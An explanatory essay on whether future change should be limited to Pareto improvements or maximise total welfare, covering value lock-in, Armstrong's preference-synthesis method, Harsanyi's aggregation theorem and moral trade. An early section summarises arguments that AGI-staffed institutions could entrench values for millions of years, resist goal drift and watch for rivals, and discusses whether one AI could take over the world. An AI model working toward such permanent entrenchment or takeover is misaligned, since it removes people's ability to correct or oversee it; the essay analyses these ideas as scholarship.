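# Should future change be limited to what leaves no one worse off? Pareto limits, total welfare and the lock-in of values

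## What are the two rules, and where was the choice between them posed?

Welfare economics, the branch of economics that ranks social arrangements by how well people fare under them, offers two rules for judging a proposed change. The no-worse-off rule permits a change only if it leaves everyone at least as well off as at some starting point. The welfare-maximising rule picks the option with the highest total welfare, even if some people lose. The rules agree about many changes but conflict when a change brings large gains to some people and losses to others.

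In ordinary politics the choice between the two rules is seldom final, because a later generation can revisit it. Some philosophers and researchers think later generations could lose that ability, a danger they call value lock-in. *Value lock-in*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines it as a state in which nobody can any longer change the values that determine the long-term future of life from Earth. If today's values were locked in, people would still invent things, move around and have children, and some rule would have to determine which changes they may make.

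### Why lock-in might be feasible

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is developed, it would be technically possible to store a detailed specification of almost any set of values without losing information. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that people could then build an institution, staffed by AI systems, that pursued those values faithfully. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers backed the institution, it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

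Digital error correction keeps a text or a mind intact, and with copies in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all. Preventing drift is harder, since a system's goals may change as it learns, much as people's do. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system to judge each novel or high-stakes decision. It could also ask many copies with slightly different experiences and take the majority vote, which would cancel out random drift. An institution that already dominated the world could easily watch for anyone building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution. Only alien civilisations and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources would still limit it.

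These claims are about what is feasible, and Forethought does not estimate how likely anyone is to do it. The three researchers grant that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. They also grant that institutions with very different starting points might reach similar conclusions if they keep doing moral philosophy. In that case, only institutions that refused to think further would keep their original values. The researchers define lock-in more loosely than the EA Forum does. They say global value lock-in happens when the range of values that powerful actors might end up holding becomes much smaller, so it can come in degrees.

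The philosopher William MacAskill had argued along similar lines in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The economist Robin Hanson quotes the argument at length and disputes it in the Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. MacAskill starts from the point that people can copy software exactly, so an AGI agent could outlive any machine it runs on. Those in power could build agents that share their goals, write the goals down for an AI to carry out, or upload their own minds. If one value system became dominant across the world, no competitor would remain to dislodge it.

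Hanson answers that long life does not produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values change a great deal. Software can also last indefinitely, but it degrades. Permanent rule would therefore require a power that somehow kept its values fixed and also took over the world, and he doubts that one AI system would race ahead of everyone else. His point about longevity has less force against Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, whose argument relies more on resets and votes. His doubt about a takeover applies to them more directly, because they assume a dominant institution and do not show how one would arise.

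MacAskill opposes freezing today's values. He favours a "long reflection", a safe period, possibly lasting many centuries, in which people work out what a good society would be before they do anything irreversible. But he concedes that this would mean locking in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in, which he calls the lock-in paradox. (Hanson worries that any central power strong enough to protect the reflection would create the stability MacAskill fears.) So even an opponent of lock-in has to decide which later changes the protected institutions should allow.

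### The two rules in numbers

The no-worse-off rule rests on the idea of a Pareto improvement, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off, and no one worse off, than in a stated baseline situation. In symbols, let *w*ᵢ(*x*) be the welfare of person *i* in outcome *x*, and let *b* be the baseline. Then *x* is a Pareto improvement on *b* if *w*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *w*ᵢ(*b*) for every person *i*, and *w*ᵢ(*x*) > *w*ᵢ(*b*) for at least one.

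An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no available alternative would benefit someone without making anyone else worse off. Total welfare is the sum of everyone's welfare, *w*₁(*x*) + *w*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ(*x*), or a weighted sum in which some people's welfare counts for more.

Suppose that a society has three members, Ann, Ben and Cem, each of whom now has a welfare of 5.

| Option | Ann | Ben | Cem | Total | Gain in total | Pareto improvement on the present? |
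|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | – | – |
| P | 7 | 6 | 5 | 18 | 3 | Yes |
| M | 14 | 9 | 3 | 26 | 11 | No: Cem loses 2 |
| C (M, then a transfer) | 11 | 8 | 6 | 25 | 10 | Yes |

If nobody can pass welfare to anyone else, the society can stay as it is or choose P or M. The welfare-maximising rule selects M, which gains 11 units in total but leaves Cem at 3. The no-worse-off rule forbids M, and the best option it permits is P, which gains 3 units.

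Transfers change this a good deal. Suppose that, starting from M, Ann gives up 3 units and Ben gives up 1. Cem receives 3 of those 4, and the last unit is lost in the transfer. The result is C. All three people are now above 5, so the no-worse-off rule permits it, and the society has gained 10 of the possible 11 units. In *Exploring cooperation*, an essay on the conditions for cooperation, David Manheim complains that strictly requiring Pareto improvements rules out many changes that would be improvements overall. In this example, his complaint is serious if transfers are impossible, but if they are possible, the rule forgoes only one unit of the possible gain.

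While C is unavailable, P is Pareto-efficient, because the only way to make Ann and Ben better off is to move to M, which makes Cem worse off. Once C becomes available, P is no longer efficient, since C is better for all three. But M and C are then both efficient, so efficiency alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

The no-worse-off rule also can't be applied until someone names a baseline. C passes when measured from the present. If the society had already moved to M, the same transfer would fail, because Ann would drop from 14 to 11 and Ben from 9 to 8. In *Pareto Fail*, Bruenig (2015) uses land to make this point against people who hold that economic justice allows only Pareto improvements, and who tend to favour laissez-faire capitalism. At first nobody owns any land and anyone may walk on it, so turning a parcel into private property takes something away from everyone except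 the new owner. It therefore fails the test that these people apply to later changes. They can avoid this result by choosing a baseline in which land is already owned, but then they have to defend that choice.

The welfare-maximising rule requires adding up welfare across people, which assumes that a unit of Ann's welfare is comparable with a unit of Cem's. Identifying a Pareto improvement requires knowing only which of two outcomes is better for each person, taken separately. Suppose the scale was wrong and each of Cem's units is really worth six of the others'. M then totals 14 + 9 + 18 = 41 and P totals 7 + 6 + 30 = 43, so P beats M. P overtakes M once a unit of Cem's is worth more than five of the others', and C overtakes M once it is worth more than one and a third. Rescaling Cem's units does not affect which options are Pareto improvements.

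People disagree about how hard the comparison is in practice. In an exchange preserved in *All of Davidmanheim's Comments + Replies*, a page on a forum for AI safety research, Manheim objected that aggregating preferences runs into several impossibility results, which are proofs that no method can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who works on how to give AI systems human values, accepted the theoretical difficulties but thought the practical task much more feasible. He proposed putting each agent's utilities (numerical scores for how well an outcome satisfies that agent) on a "not-too-unreasonable scale", adding them, and maximising the sum. That may well be workable, but the choice of scale decides whether Cem ends up with 5 or with 3, and two scales that both look reasonable could give opposite answers.

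### The exchange of 2019

Someone also put the choice between the two rules to Armstrong, in the comments under one of his posts on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI. In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, Armstrong (2019) considers possible futures so unlike the present that familiar moral words no longer fit. His main example is a race of willing slaves, whose makers shaped them to enjoy servitude. Another, from Douglas Adams, is an animal bred to want to be eaten. Once such beings exist, it is unclear what anyone should do for them. There is no point in freeing a slave who wants to serve, and changing the slave's wishes by force conflicts with other things people value.

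Armstrong advises avoiding such situations. He proposes an automatic penalty for any situation in which the usual associations of a strong preference no longer hold. Other considerations can outweigh the penalty. He mentions changes in sexual norms, where people might be content with the new situation after reflecting on it. He acknowledges that the penalty builds an explicit bias towards the status quo into the account of what people want, and he defends the bias as prudence. A commenter in the thread gave him another reason for it. Someone who is good at maximising will bring about whichever situation they have scored highest, so a large overestimate leads to a bad outcome, whereas an underestimate only means they miss an opportunity.

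Another commenter tested the idea with what they called the reversal heuristic, which is the reversal test from *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006), a paper on status quo bias in applied ethics. As EA Forum's *Reversal test* explains it, anyone who thinks that a change in some quantity would be bad should consider a change in the opposite direction. If that also seems bad, they should explain why the present level happens to be the best one. The commenter imagined a world whose inhabitants are happier than people are now, because their desires are fully compatible, but who cannot conceive of liberty or prestige. They asked whether anyone should change these inhabitants back, and whether people today should change themselves into beings like that. The commenter found both questions ambiguous and at first concluded that some bias towards the status quo was justified.

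Armstrong replied that he was trying to work out actual human values, so current values get a special place, and a change to different values counts as a loss from the present point of view. The commenter agreed but was still confused, because the reversal heuristic seemed to count against giving current values a special place. They asked whether the approach, taken to an extreme, would not mean "locking in the status-quo as a base for allowing only pareto improvements", at the expense of overall utilitarian gains. They added that "Pareto-topia" explicitly allows for such a condition. The word refers to Eric Drexler's argument in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018) that greatly expanded resources could make possible futures that "more or less everyone" would strongly prefer. The commenter wanted to know whether the condition is ideal or "a necessary compromise".

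Armstrong replied that his approach locks in the moral or preference status quo, after which "non-Pareto overall gains are fine". He added that even the locking-in explicitly trades some values off against others, so no "only Pareto" restriction applies.

The commenter and Armstrong had different baselines in mind. The commenter meant a state baseline, which fixes how well off each person is and lets nobody fall below that level. A floor of (5, 5, 5) rules out M. Armstrong meant a preference baseline, a fixed set of preferences used to judge all later outcomes. If we fix what Ann, Ben and Cem want today and add up how well each option satisfies those preferences, M can win even though Cem loses.

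Later in the thread, Armstrong narrowed his aim further, to the values of a specific human at a specific time. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's “Research Agenda v0.9”* summarizes the method he was about to publish as gathering a person's many partial preferences and combining them into a single utility function. He left for later the questions of whose values to include and how much change to allow, which he thought would become a lot easier once the method worked.

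His reply dealt with half of what the commenter had asked. He did not say whether the no-worse-off rule is an ideal or a concession people make to avoid fighting. The half he did answer is less settled than it sounds, because trading one value against another inside one person's head differs from trading Cem's welfare for Ann's. Do fixed preferences still leave room for gains when the values belong to different people? And if the aim is to preserve the whole present mix of values, held by billions of people who disagree, how should anyone handle the conflicts within it?

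## Does fixing today's preferences rule out changes that leave someone worse off?

Fixing today's preferences does not rule out changes that leave someone worse off. It settles how to score later outcomes, but a society still has to decide whether anyone's score may fall.

Let *u*ᵢ(*x*) be a number for how well outcome *x* satisfies the preferences that person *i* holds today, and let *a*ᵢ be a positive weight for that person. A society that fixes preferences and then maximises welfare follows this rule:

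> Choose the *x* with the highest *a*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *a*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*).

A society that also protects everyone's present position adds a condition:

> Choose the *x* with the highest such sum among those where *u*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(present) for every person *i*.

Both formulas use the preference baseline, since they judge every later outcome by today's *u*ᵢ. Only the second also uses the state baseline, by requiring that nobody falls below *u*ᵢ(present). With equal weights and no transfers possible, the first formula selects M for Ann, Ben and Cem (14, 9 and 3), while the second selects P (7, 6 and 5).

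A society can also have a state baseline without a preference baseline. Suppose Cem hates cities, but a change would move him to one and he would come to love it. He would be better off by his new preferences, so a floor that uses those permits the move, while a floor that uses today's preferences forbids it. Armstrong's rule, which has no floor, counts the move as a loss for Cem but permits it if Ann and Ben gain enough.

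### How Armstrong would build one person's preferences

Armstrong's claim that no "only Pareto" restriction applies came from a method he was then finishing, which turns one person's preferences at one time into a single utility function. He published the method as a research agenda in June 2019 and explained it that September in a podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019).

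Armstrong and a co-author had already shown that nobody can infer a person's preferences from behaviour without also assuming something about how rational that person is. So he starts by looking for preferences in mental models, the small pictures of the world that people use to compare options. Someone deciding whether to invite a friend to the cinema has a model that contains the film, themselves and the friend, and judges that the evening would be better with the friend there. Armstrong calls this judgement, which depends on almost nothing outside the model, a partial preference.

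A preference about one evening doesn't help much with the rest of the future, so the procedure next generalises it. It groups the preference with similar ones, about films or about company, and extends them to less familiar cases. For example, it might have to determine whether a friend in very convincing virtual reality counts as company.

The preferences then need a common scale, since a utility function has no natural unit. Armstrong used what he calls mean-max normalisation, which gives the best possible outcome a score of 1 and the average outcome a score of 0. He admits that he found no method with all the formal properties one would want. The procedure weights each preference by how strongly the person feels about it and adds up the weighted scores.

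Finally, the procedure adjusts the result to reflect meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, someone may want a slice of cake now, want to be thin later, and wish the second desire had more influence over them. The procedure would then give that desire more weight. If people have strong views about how to combine their preferences, those views can also override Armstrong's defaults.

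Suppose that this procedure gives Ann a weight of 0.6 on liberty and 0.4 on comfort. She could join a community that runs its members' lives for them, where she would lose 2 units of liberty and gain 5 units of comfort. The move scores 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 5 = +0.8, so it is an improvement by her own preferences, even though it leaves one of her values less satisfied. If she wished she cared more about liberty, that meta-preference might shift the weights to 0.75 and 0.25, and the same move would score −0.25. The score turns negative when the weight on liberty exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71.

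In this sense, Armstrong's method "explicitly trades off" some values against others. But he adds scores together only for preferences about the world. Preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to believe only the truth, seem to him more fragile, and he would combine them more smoothly so that none loses too much. One way is to use a smoothed minimum, which gives most influence to whichever preference is doing worst. If Ann starts at 5 on both values, the move takes her to 3 on liberty and 10 on comfort. Her weighted sum rises from 5 to 5.8, but her lower score drops from 5 to 3, so a rule based only on the minimum would reject the move. Armstrong therefore gives some of a person's values a weaker version of the protection that a state baseline gives to people.

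Ann would not have a veto over the result. Armstrong wants to respect the person's starting preferences as far as possible, but the procedure drops those based on factual mistakes and may alter others when it makes vague ones consistent. He also expects people in general to reject whatever utility function the procedure gives them, largely because someone else produced it, and he has no way to build that reluctance into the method. Both formulas have this problem, since their *u*ᵢ(*x*) would come from the procedure. Ann could insist that an outcome left her worse off even if her official score was higher there than in the present.

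*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) contains a more basic objection, that utility functions neglect the fact that a person's values may be incommensurable, meaning there is no common scale on which to weigh them. If Ann's liberty and comfort are incommensurable, no pair of weights is correct, and the score of +0.8 only reflects the weights that somebody chose. The only clear improvements for her would be changes that reduce neither, which is the no-worse-off rule applied to values instead of people.

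Armstrong's defence of utility functions is mostly practical. He argues that a complicated enough function can represent almost any set of preferences, and that people who lack one leave their choices to chance. Someone who would swap a chocolate mousse for a cherry pie, the cherry pie for a maple pie and the maple pie for the mousse ends up with a dessert that depends on the order of the offers. This is a good reason for Ann to settle on an exchange rate between liberty and comfort, but it doesn't show that she already had one. Armstrong would probably not mind, since he thinks people construct their utility functions rather than discover them.

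### From one person to several

Suppose that Ann does have an exchange rate between liberty and comfort. It comes from her own feelings, and she both bears the loss and enjoys the gain. When a society moves to M, Cem loses 2 units of welfare and gets nothing in return, while Ann and Ben gain. There is no single mind whose feelings could set the rate at which Cem's welfare trades for Ann's. So although people reasonably give up some of one value for more of another, it takes a separate argument to show that a society may make one member lose for the sake of the others.

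Armstrong's agenda has a passage on combining the preferences of different people, but he told the Future of Life Institute that he included it to say "I don't want to talk about this issue" in the agenda. The passage mentions some possibilities, the simplest being the scaled sum that he proposed to Manheim. He also suggests first removing hostile preferences, meaning preferences for other people to fare badly. His method therefore supports his reply to the commenter only for trade-offs within one person. When he said that "non-Pareto overall gains are fine", he was assuming that the same holds between people.

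### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The best-known argument for adding up welfare across people comes from the economist John Harsanyi (1955). He begins *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* by conceding that the old idea of social welfare, as a sum of utilities that people can measure and compare by intuition, had not withstood criticism. He then derives a sum of utilities from premises that don't include adding up people's welfare.

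The premises concern prospects, which are lotteries over outcomes. The first is that each person's ranking of prospects obeys expected utility theory. This means we can assign utilities to outcomes so that the person always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The theory requires, among other things, that the person can compare any two prospects, and that mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both never reverses the preference. The second premise is that the overall ranking, which is the ranking of prospects by how good they are for society as a whole, obeys the same theory. The third, ex-ante Pareto, is that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

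Given these premises, the overall ranking must match the first formula above, a weighted sum of individual utilities, *a*₁*u*₁(*x*) + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*), with every weight positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof without much mathematics. In a version with Ann and Ben, give each person's worst outcome a utility of 0 and each person's best a utility of 1. Let *W*(*r*, *s*) be the overall value when Ann is at *r* and Ben is at *s*, and set *W*(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two coin tosses:

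- On heads Ann gets *r* and Ben gets *s*, and on tails both get 0.
- On heads Ann gets *r* and Ben gets 0, and on tails Ann gets 0 and Ben gets *s*.

In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of *r* or 0, and Ben has an even chance of *s* or 0. Neither has reason to prefer one toss to the other, so by ex-ante Pareto the tosses are equally good overall. That gives ½*W*(*r*, *s*) = ½*W*(*r*, 0) + ½*W*(0, *s*), and therefore *W*(*r*, *s*) = *W*(*r*, 0) + *W*(0, *s*). If Ben stays at 0, the overall ranking must match Ann's, so *W*(*r*, 0) is *r* times a constant. The same holds for Ben, so *W*(*r*, *s*) is a weighted sum of *r* and *s*. The proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can be combined with any outcome for Ben. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider this assumption harmless, because ethical theory can consider situations that are only logically possible.

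The theorem fits Armstrong's approach well in one respect, because it assumes one fixed set of individual preferences and a preference baseline supplies one. Weymark (2012) classes it as a "single-profile" result for this reason in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, a chapter first published in 1991.

Harsanyi's theorem does not supply the weights. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato sets out how each version of the Pareto premise restricts them. If the premise covers only cases where everyone is indifferent, some weights may be negative. If it also requires the overall ranking to agree whenever everyone thinks one prospect at least as good as another, no weight is negative, but somebody could still have a weight of zero. Only the full premise makes every weight positive. If each person cares about something that leaves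 everyone else indifferent, a given overall ranking fixes the weights up to a common multiple. But many overall rankings meet Harsanyi's premises, one for each choice of positive weights, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer any of them.

### Efficient, but not an improvement for everyone

Any outcome that maximises a positively weighted sum is Pareto-efficient. Suppose *x* has the highest sum. If some available *y* made one person better off than *x* does and nobody worse off, *y* would have a higher sum, which is a contradiction. But an efficient outcome can still leave someone worse off than they are now, as M does to Cem.

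The second formula also picks an efficient outcome. If *x* has the highest sum among the outcomes that leave everyone at least as well off as they are now, then any outcome better than *x* for someone and worse for no one would also meet that condition and have a higher sum, so no such outcome is available. A society therefore can't choose between the two formulas on grounds of efficiency.

The name "Pareto" is used for two claims that are easy to confuse. Harsanyi's premise is that a change is an improvement if it benefits someone and harms no one. The no-worse-off rule adds that no other change may go ahead. Harsanyi does not assume this, and his premises conflict with one natural way of stating it.

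Suppose the numbers for Ann, Ben and Cem are utilities, and that another option, M′, swaps Ann's and Cem's numbers, giving Ann 3, Ben 9 and Cem 14. Suppose also that a society ranks both M and M′ below the present because each leaves someone under 5. By expected utility theory, a coin toss between M and M′ is then also worse than the present. But before the toss, Ann and Cem each expect 8.5 and Ben expects 9. All three prefer the toss to staying at 5, so by ex-ante Pareto the toss is better than the present. A society that ranks M and M′ below the present therefore can't satisfy both expected utility theory and ex-ante Pareto.

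The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* discusses coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal to have an AI act on what humanity would want after better-informed reflection. It warns that any method of combining preferences other than a weighted sum can lead an AI to a choice that is bad for every member of the population. A society that refuses the coin toss makes such a choice, since everyone in it would rather have taken the gamble.

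Defenders of the no-worse-off rule have two possible replies. The first is to reject ex-ante Pareto. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, some philosophers accept the Pareto principle for outcomes that are certain but not for risky prospects. Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, mentions one motive for this, the belief that equality between people matters in itself. The coin toss between M and M′ gives Ann and Cem equal chances but is certain to leave one much better off than the other.

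The other response is to separate what is better from what is permissible. Greaves divides textbook utilitarianism into an account of well-being, a rule for adding it up, and a claim about how the goodness of outcomes bears on what people ought to do. Harsanyi's theorem concerns only the adding up. Someone can therefore accept that M is a better outcome than P and still deny that Ann and Ben may impose it on Cem. This seems the stronger defence, because it doesn't require rejecting any of Harsanyi's premises. But its defenders must sometimes forbid a change that they consider better.

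### Do Harsanyi's utilities measure welfare?

The economist Amartya Sen, and later Weymark, accepted the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but denied that it justified utilitarianism. The utilities in the theorem come from how people rank lotteries, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a gain of 2 units of utility is twice as large a gain in welfare as a gain of 1.

Suppose that the numbers in the table of options for Ann, Ben and Cem measure welfare, and that each person is cautious about gambling with welfare, so that their utility is its square root. With equal weights, M now scores √14 + √9 + √3 ≈ 8.47, while C, the option in which Ann and Ben compensate Cem, scores √11 + √8 + √6 ≈ 8.59. C has the higher sum of utilities, even though M contains more welfare (26 units against 25). Choosing C for this reason applies prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its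 recipient is. But prioritarianism doesn't set a floor on anyone's welfare. P scores only about 7.33, so if C is not available, M is still chosen and Cem still ends up worse off.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think the theorem is of lasting interest because it links the right attitude to risk within one life with the right attitude to inequality between lives. The theorem leads to utilitarianism if an even chance of doubling or losing one's welfare is exactly as good for a person as keeping it, and to prioritarianism if people should be more careful than that. This gives some support to the step from one person to several that Armstrong left out, though it concerns trade-offs between a person's possible futures, not between values such as liberty and comfort.

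Greaves defends Harsanyi on different grounds. She thinks the word "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory supplied one, so Sen had no independent quantity to contrast with Harsanyi's. In an analogy of hers that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk repeat, someone can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through a door, but "twice the size" could mean twice the side, twice the face area or twice the volume. Harsanyi chose one way to measure well-being, and his conclusion holds with that measure, so Greaves concludes that the dispute is about words.

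She may be right about which scale should be called "welfare", but that doesn't affect the choice between M and C. If Ann, Ben and Cem are cautious about risk in the way described, the equally weighted sum of their utilities still favours C.

### Where the weights would come from

Greaves accepts another part of the criticism. Harsanyi's theorem takes each person's utility scale from that person's own ranking of lotteries, so it provides no standard for comparing Ann's units with Cem's. It therefore shows at most that the good is some weighted sum of people's utilities, and with suitable weights almost any efficient outcome can be ranked best.

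Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that a principle of impartiality would close the gap. Under this principle, two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Together with the theorem, this puts everyone on the same scale. But people can apply the principle only if they can already tell when Cem is as well off as Ann. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that people can make such comparisons, partly by using as a unit the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, a more sensitive person would then gain more welfare than others from the same rise in income. The unit also measures happiness, but a society that has fixed people's preferences has not thereby fixed their happiness.

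Someone might instead use Armstrong's mean-max normalisation between people, which would at least avoid judging whose feelings are stronger. Each person's best available outcome would score 1 and their average outcome 0. The table compares P and M on different scales. Option N, in the last row, leaves Ann and Ben at 5 and drops Cem to 0.

| Scale | Options considered | Score of P | Score of M | Choice |
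|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | Present, P, M | 18 | 26 | M |
| Mean-max | Present, P, M | 0.40 | 0.00 | P |
| Mean-max | Present, P, M, N | 0.79 | 1.86 | M |

In the second row, Cem's scores range over only 2 units, so each of his units counts as much as eight of Ann's, and he keeps his 5. Adding N, an option nobody would choose, lowers Cem's average and makes each of his units count for less, which returns the verdict to M. Ann and Ben would therefore have an incentive to get N onto the list.

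Armstrong is not very worried about this kind of sensitivity within one person. He compares someone split 50/50 between two moral theories with someone split 45/55. An AI acting on one split might produce a very different world from an AI acting on the other, but he thinks the person should find both worlds about equally acceptable once the rest of their preferences are included. That is plausible when all the gains and losses fall on the same person. But when they fall on different people, a small change in the weights can decide whether Cem loses, and he has no reason to find both results acceptable.

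When the Future of Life Institute's interviewer asked about a utility function for the whole species, Armstrong said the practical difficulty was "basically politics" and predicted a lot of fighting over the weights. He hoped powerful AI would bring such large advantages that finding an arrangement in which everybody gains, even if unevenly, would be easier than arguing over how to divide a fixed amount. Such an arrangement would be a Pareto improvement on the present. But large gains don't by themselves make the two formulas agree. Everybody gains in C, but with equal weights in the original units, the first formula still selects an option that leaves Cem at 3, because its total is one unit higher.

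## Can groups whose values stay fixed still gain by trading?

Groups can gain by trading without changing their values if they care about different things, or about the same things to different degrees. A trade is a Pareto improvement if each group finds the result better by the preferences it already had. How much the groups gain depends on what they value, and groups with some kinds of values have almost nothing to trade.

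### Ord's account of moral trade

The philosopher Toby Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about farm animals. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to fight global poverty, but he eats meat because he thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to poverty charities. Paul makes a small sacrifice, and a cause he cares about gains several hundred dollars a year. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering by donating money she would not have given for the sake of the poor alone.

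Trade is possible even between opponents. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, which both support. The deal can still work if they disagree about some of the facts. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then sees the two original donations together as equivalent to $500 for their own side, and should accept the deal if a dollar to Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar to their own campaign.

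Ord's definition of moral trade also covers cases where one side gains only money, as when Victoria pays a stranger to stop eating meat. He calls a deal "pure moral trade" when both sides consider it morally better, and this kind matters most here.

To analyse these deals, Ord gives each option two numbers, one for how good a choice it is on each party's moral view. One option is the default, meaning what happens if they make no deal. Either party will refuse an option that scores below the default on their own view. Voluntary trade therefore obeys the no-worse-off rule, with the default as the baseline, at least for the people who take part. (Outsiders may still think that the trade makes the world worse.)

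Sometimes no single option beats the default for both people. Ord imagines two people who could achieve more by working together on one project, but who each value the other's project too little to join it. Suppose each scores 5 working alone, while working together gives 12 to the one whose project they choose and 4 to the other. Tossing a coin to choose the project gives both an expected score of 8. They could also agree on one project and have its owner redirect some charitable donations to the other person's favourite cause. A society that applied the no-worse-off rule to final results would forbid the coin toss, because it leaves one person with 4, but would allow the second arrangement if the donations were large enough.

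### Why people seldom make these trades

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust, and he separates two problems. The first, factual trust, is about whether the other side keeps its promise. Victoria can't see what Paul eats when she isn't there, and the deal goes on for years. Friends may simply believe each other, and strangers could check receipts or put money in escrow that they forfeit if they cheat.

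Counterfactual trust is confidence about what the other person would have done without the deal. Victoria has to believe that Paul wasn't about to become a vegetarian, and Paul has to believe that Victoria wasn't about to give more. Contracts don't help with this. Longer deals make it worse, because even Paul may not know what he would otherwise be eating in ten years. People may also be tempted to cheat in advance. Someone who sees no harm in eating meat might start eating it in the hope that others will pay him to stop.

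Fixed values would make the second problem easier in one way. If everybody knew Paul's values and knew they couldn't change, others could predict fairly well what he would do without a deal. But people who expected to trade later would have a reason to misstate their values before the lock-in.

A few people have tried to organise moral trade on a larger scale. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites let voters in different states swap votes. A supporter of Ralph Nader in a swing state could vote for Al Gore in exchange for a Gore supporter in a safe state voting for Nader. This helped Gore in the swing state without reducing Nader's national total. In 2012 a site called Repledge was meant to match Republican donations with Democratic ones and send both to charity. It closed before any trades took place, apparently because of unresolved questions about election law.

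Ordinary people seem fairly open to the idea. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc 2025), an early draft, reports two survey experiments with about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Respondents considered deals like Rebecca and Christopher's, in which opponents redirect their political donations to a neutral cause. Large majorities were willing, though fewer would redirect donations about abortion than donations to parties. People with stronger views were less willing, and their main worry was that the other side would not keep its word, followed by discomfort about bargaining over principles. People might behave differently with their own money, but the results suggest that mistrust is a bigger obstacle than moral revulsion.

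None of these deals requires anyone to change their mind. Paul can remain a vegetarian for years and still think that animals don't matter. Pelc points out that moral trade differs from ordinary trade in how people view each other's preferences. Someone who likes raspberries benefits when other people prefer blueberries, but Victoria would rather Paul agreed with her. People with moral disagreements therefore have reason to prefer persuasion to trade, but they can still trade if lock-in rules out persuasion.

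However, trade may itself change people's values. Ord, discussing virtue ethics, suggests that the habit of not eating meat could make Paul more compassionate. A society that wanted to keep values fixed would have to prevent such changes or decide that they were harmless.

### A hundred galaxies

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, applies moral trade to the long-term future. Suppose most people would be almost fully satisfied with a pleasant, recognisably human society in the Milky Way, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible and so have a use for every galaxy. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other reachable galaxy, both get a future close to the best they could imagine.

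Suppose there are 100 galaxies, and each group's ideal future is worth 100 points to it. Group A gets 99 points from the home galaxy and 1 point from the other 99 galaxies together. Group B gets 1 point from each galaxy. At first, A holds 90% of every galaxy and B holds 10%.

| Allocation | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Before trade: A holds 90% of each galaxy, B 10% | 90 | 10 |
| After trade: A holds the home galaxy, B the other 99 | 99 | 99 |

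In this trade, A hands over its 90% share of the 99 distant galaxies, so A loses 0.9 points and B gains 89.1. In return, B gives up its tenth of the home galaxy, so B loses 0.1 points and A gains 9.9. Both groups end up better off without changing their values. A society that maximised the sum of the two scores would choose the same allocation, so the no-worse-off rule and the welfare-maximising rule lead to the same result here.

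A and B needn't agree on this exact deal, in which A gains 9 points and B gains 89. A could instead insist on taking the home galaxy and keeping 80 of the others. A would then score about 99.8 and B would score 19, which still beats B's original 10. Compared with the first deal, B would lose 80 points and A would gain almost nothing. A voluntary trade only has to leave both sides better off than before, so where they end up between these deals depends on how they bargain.

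The example also assumes that A doesn't mind what B does far away. Suppose A loses a little for every galaxy's worth of resources that B uses, because A finds B's projects distasteful. B uses 10 galaxies' worth before the trade and 99 afterwards. If A loses more than about 0.1 points per galaxy, its loss from the extra 89 galaxies outweighs its gain of 9 points, and A should refuse the deal as it stands. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes a person who needs only their own "neck of the woods" to go well, provided the rest of the future avoids things this person finds morally repugnant. A might therefore accept the trade only if B agreed to some limits on what it did with the distant galaxies.

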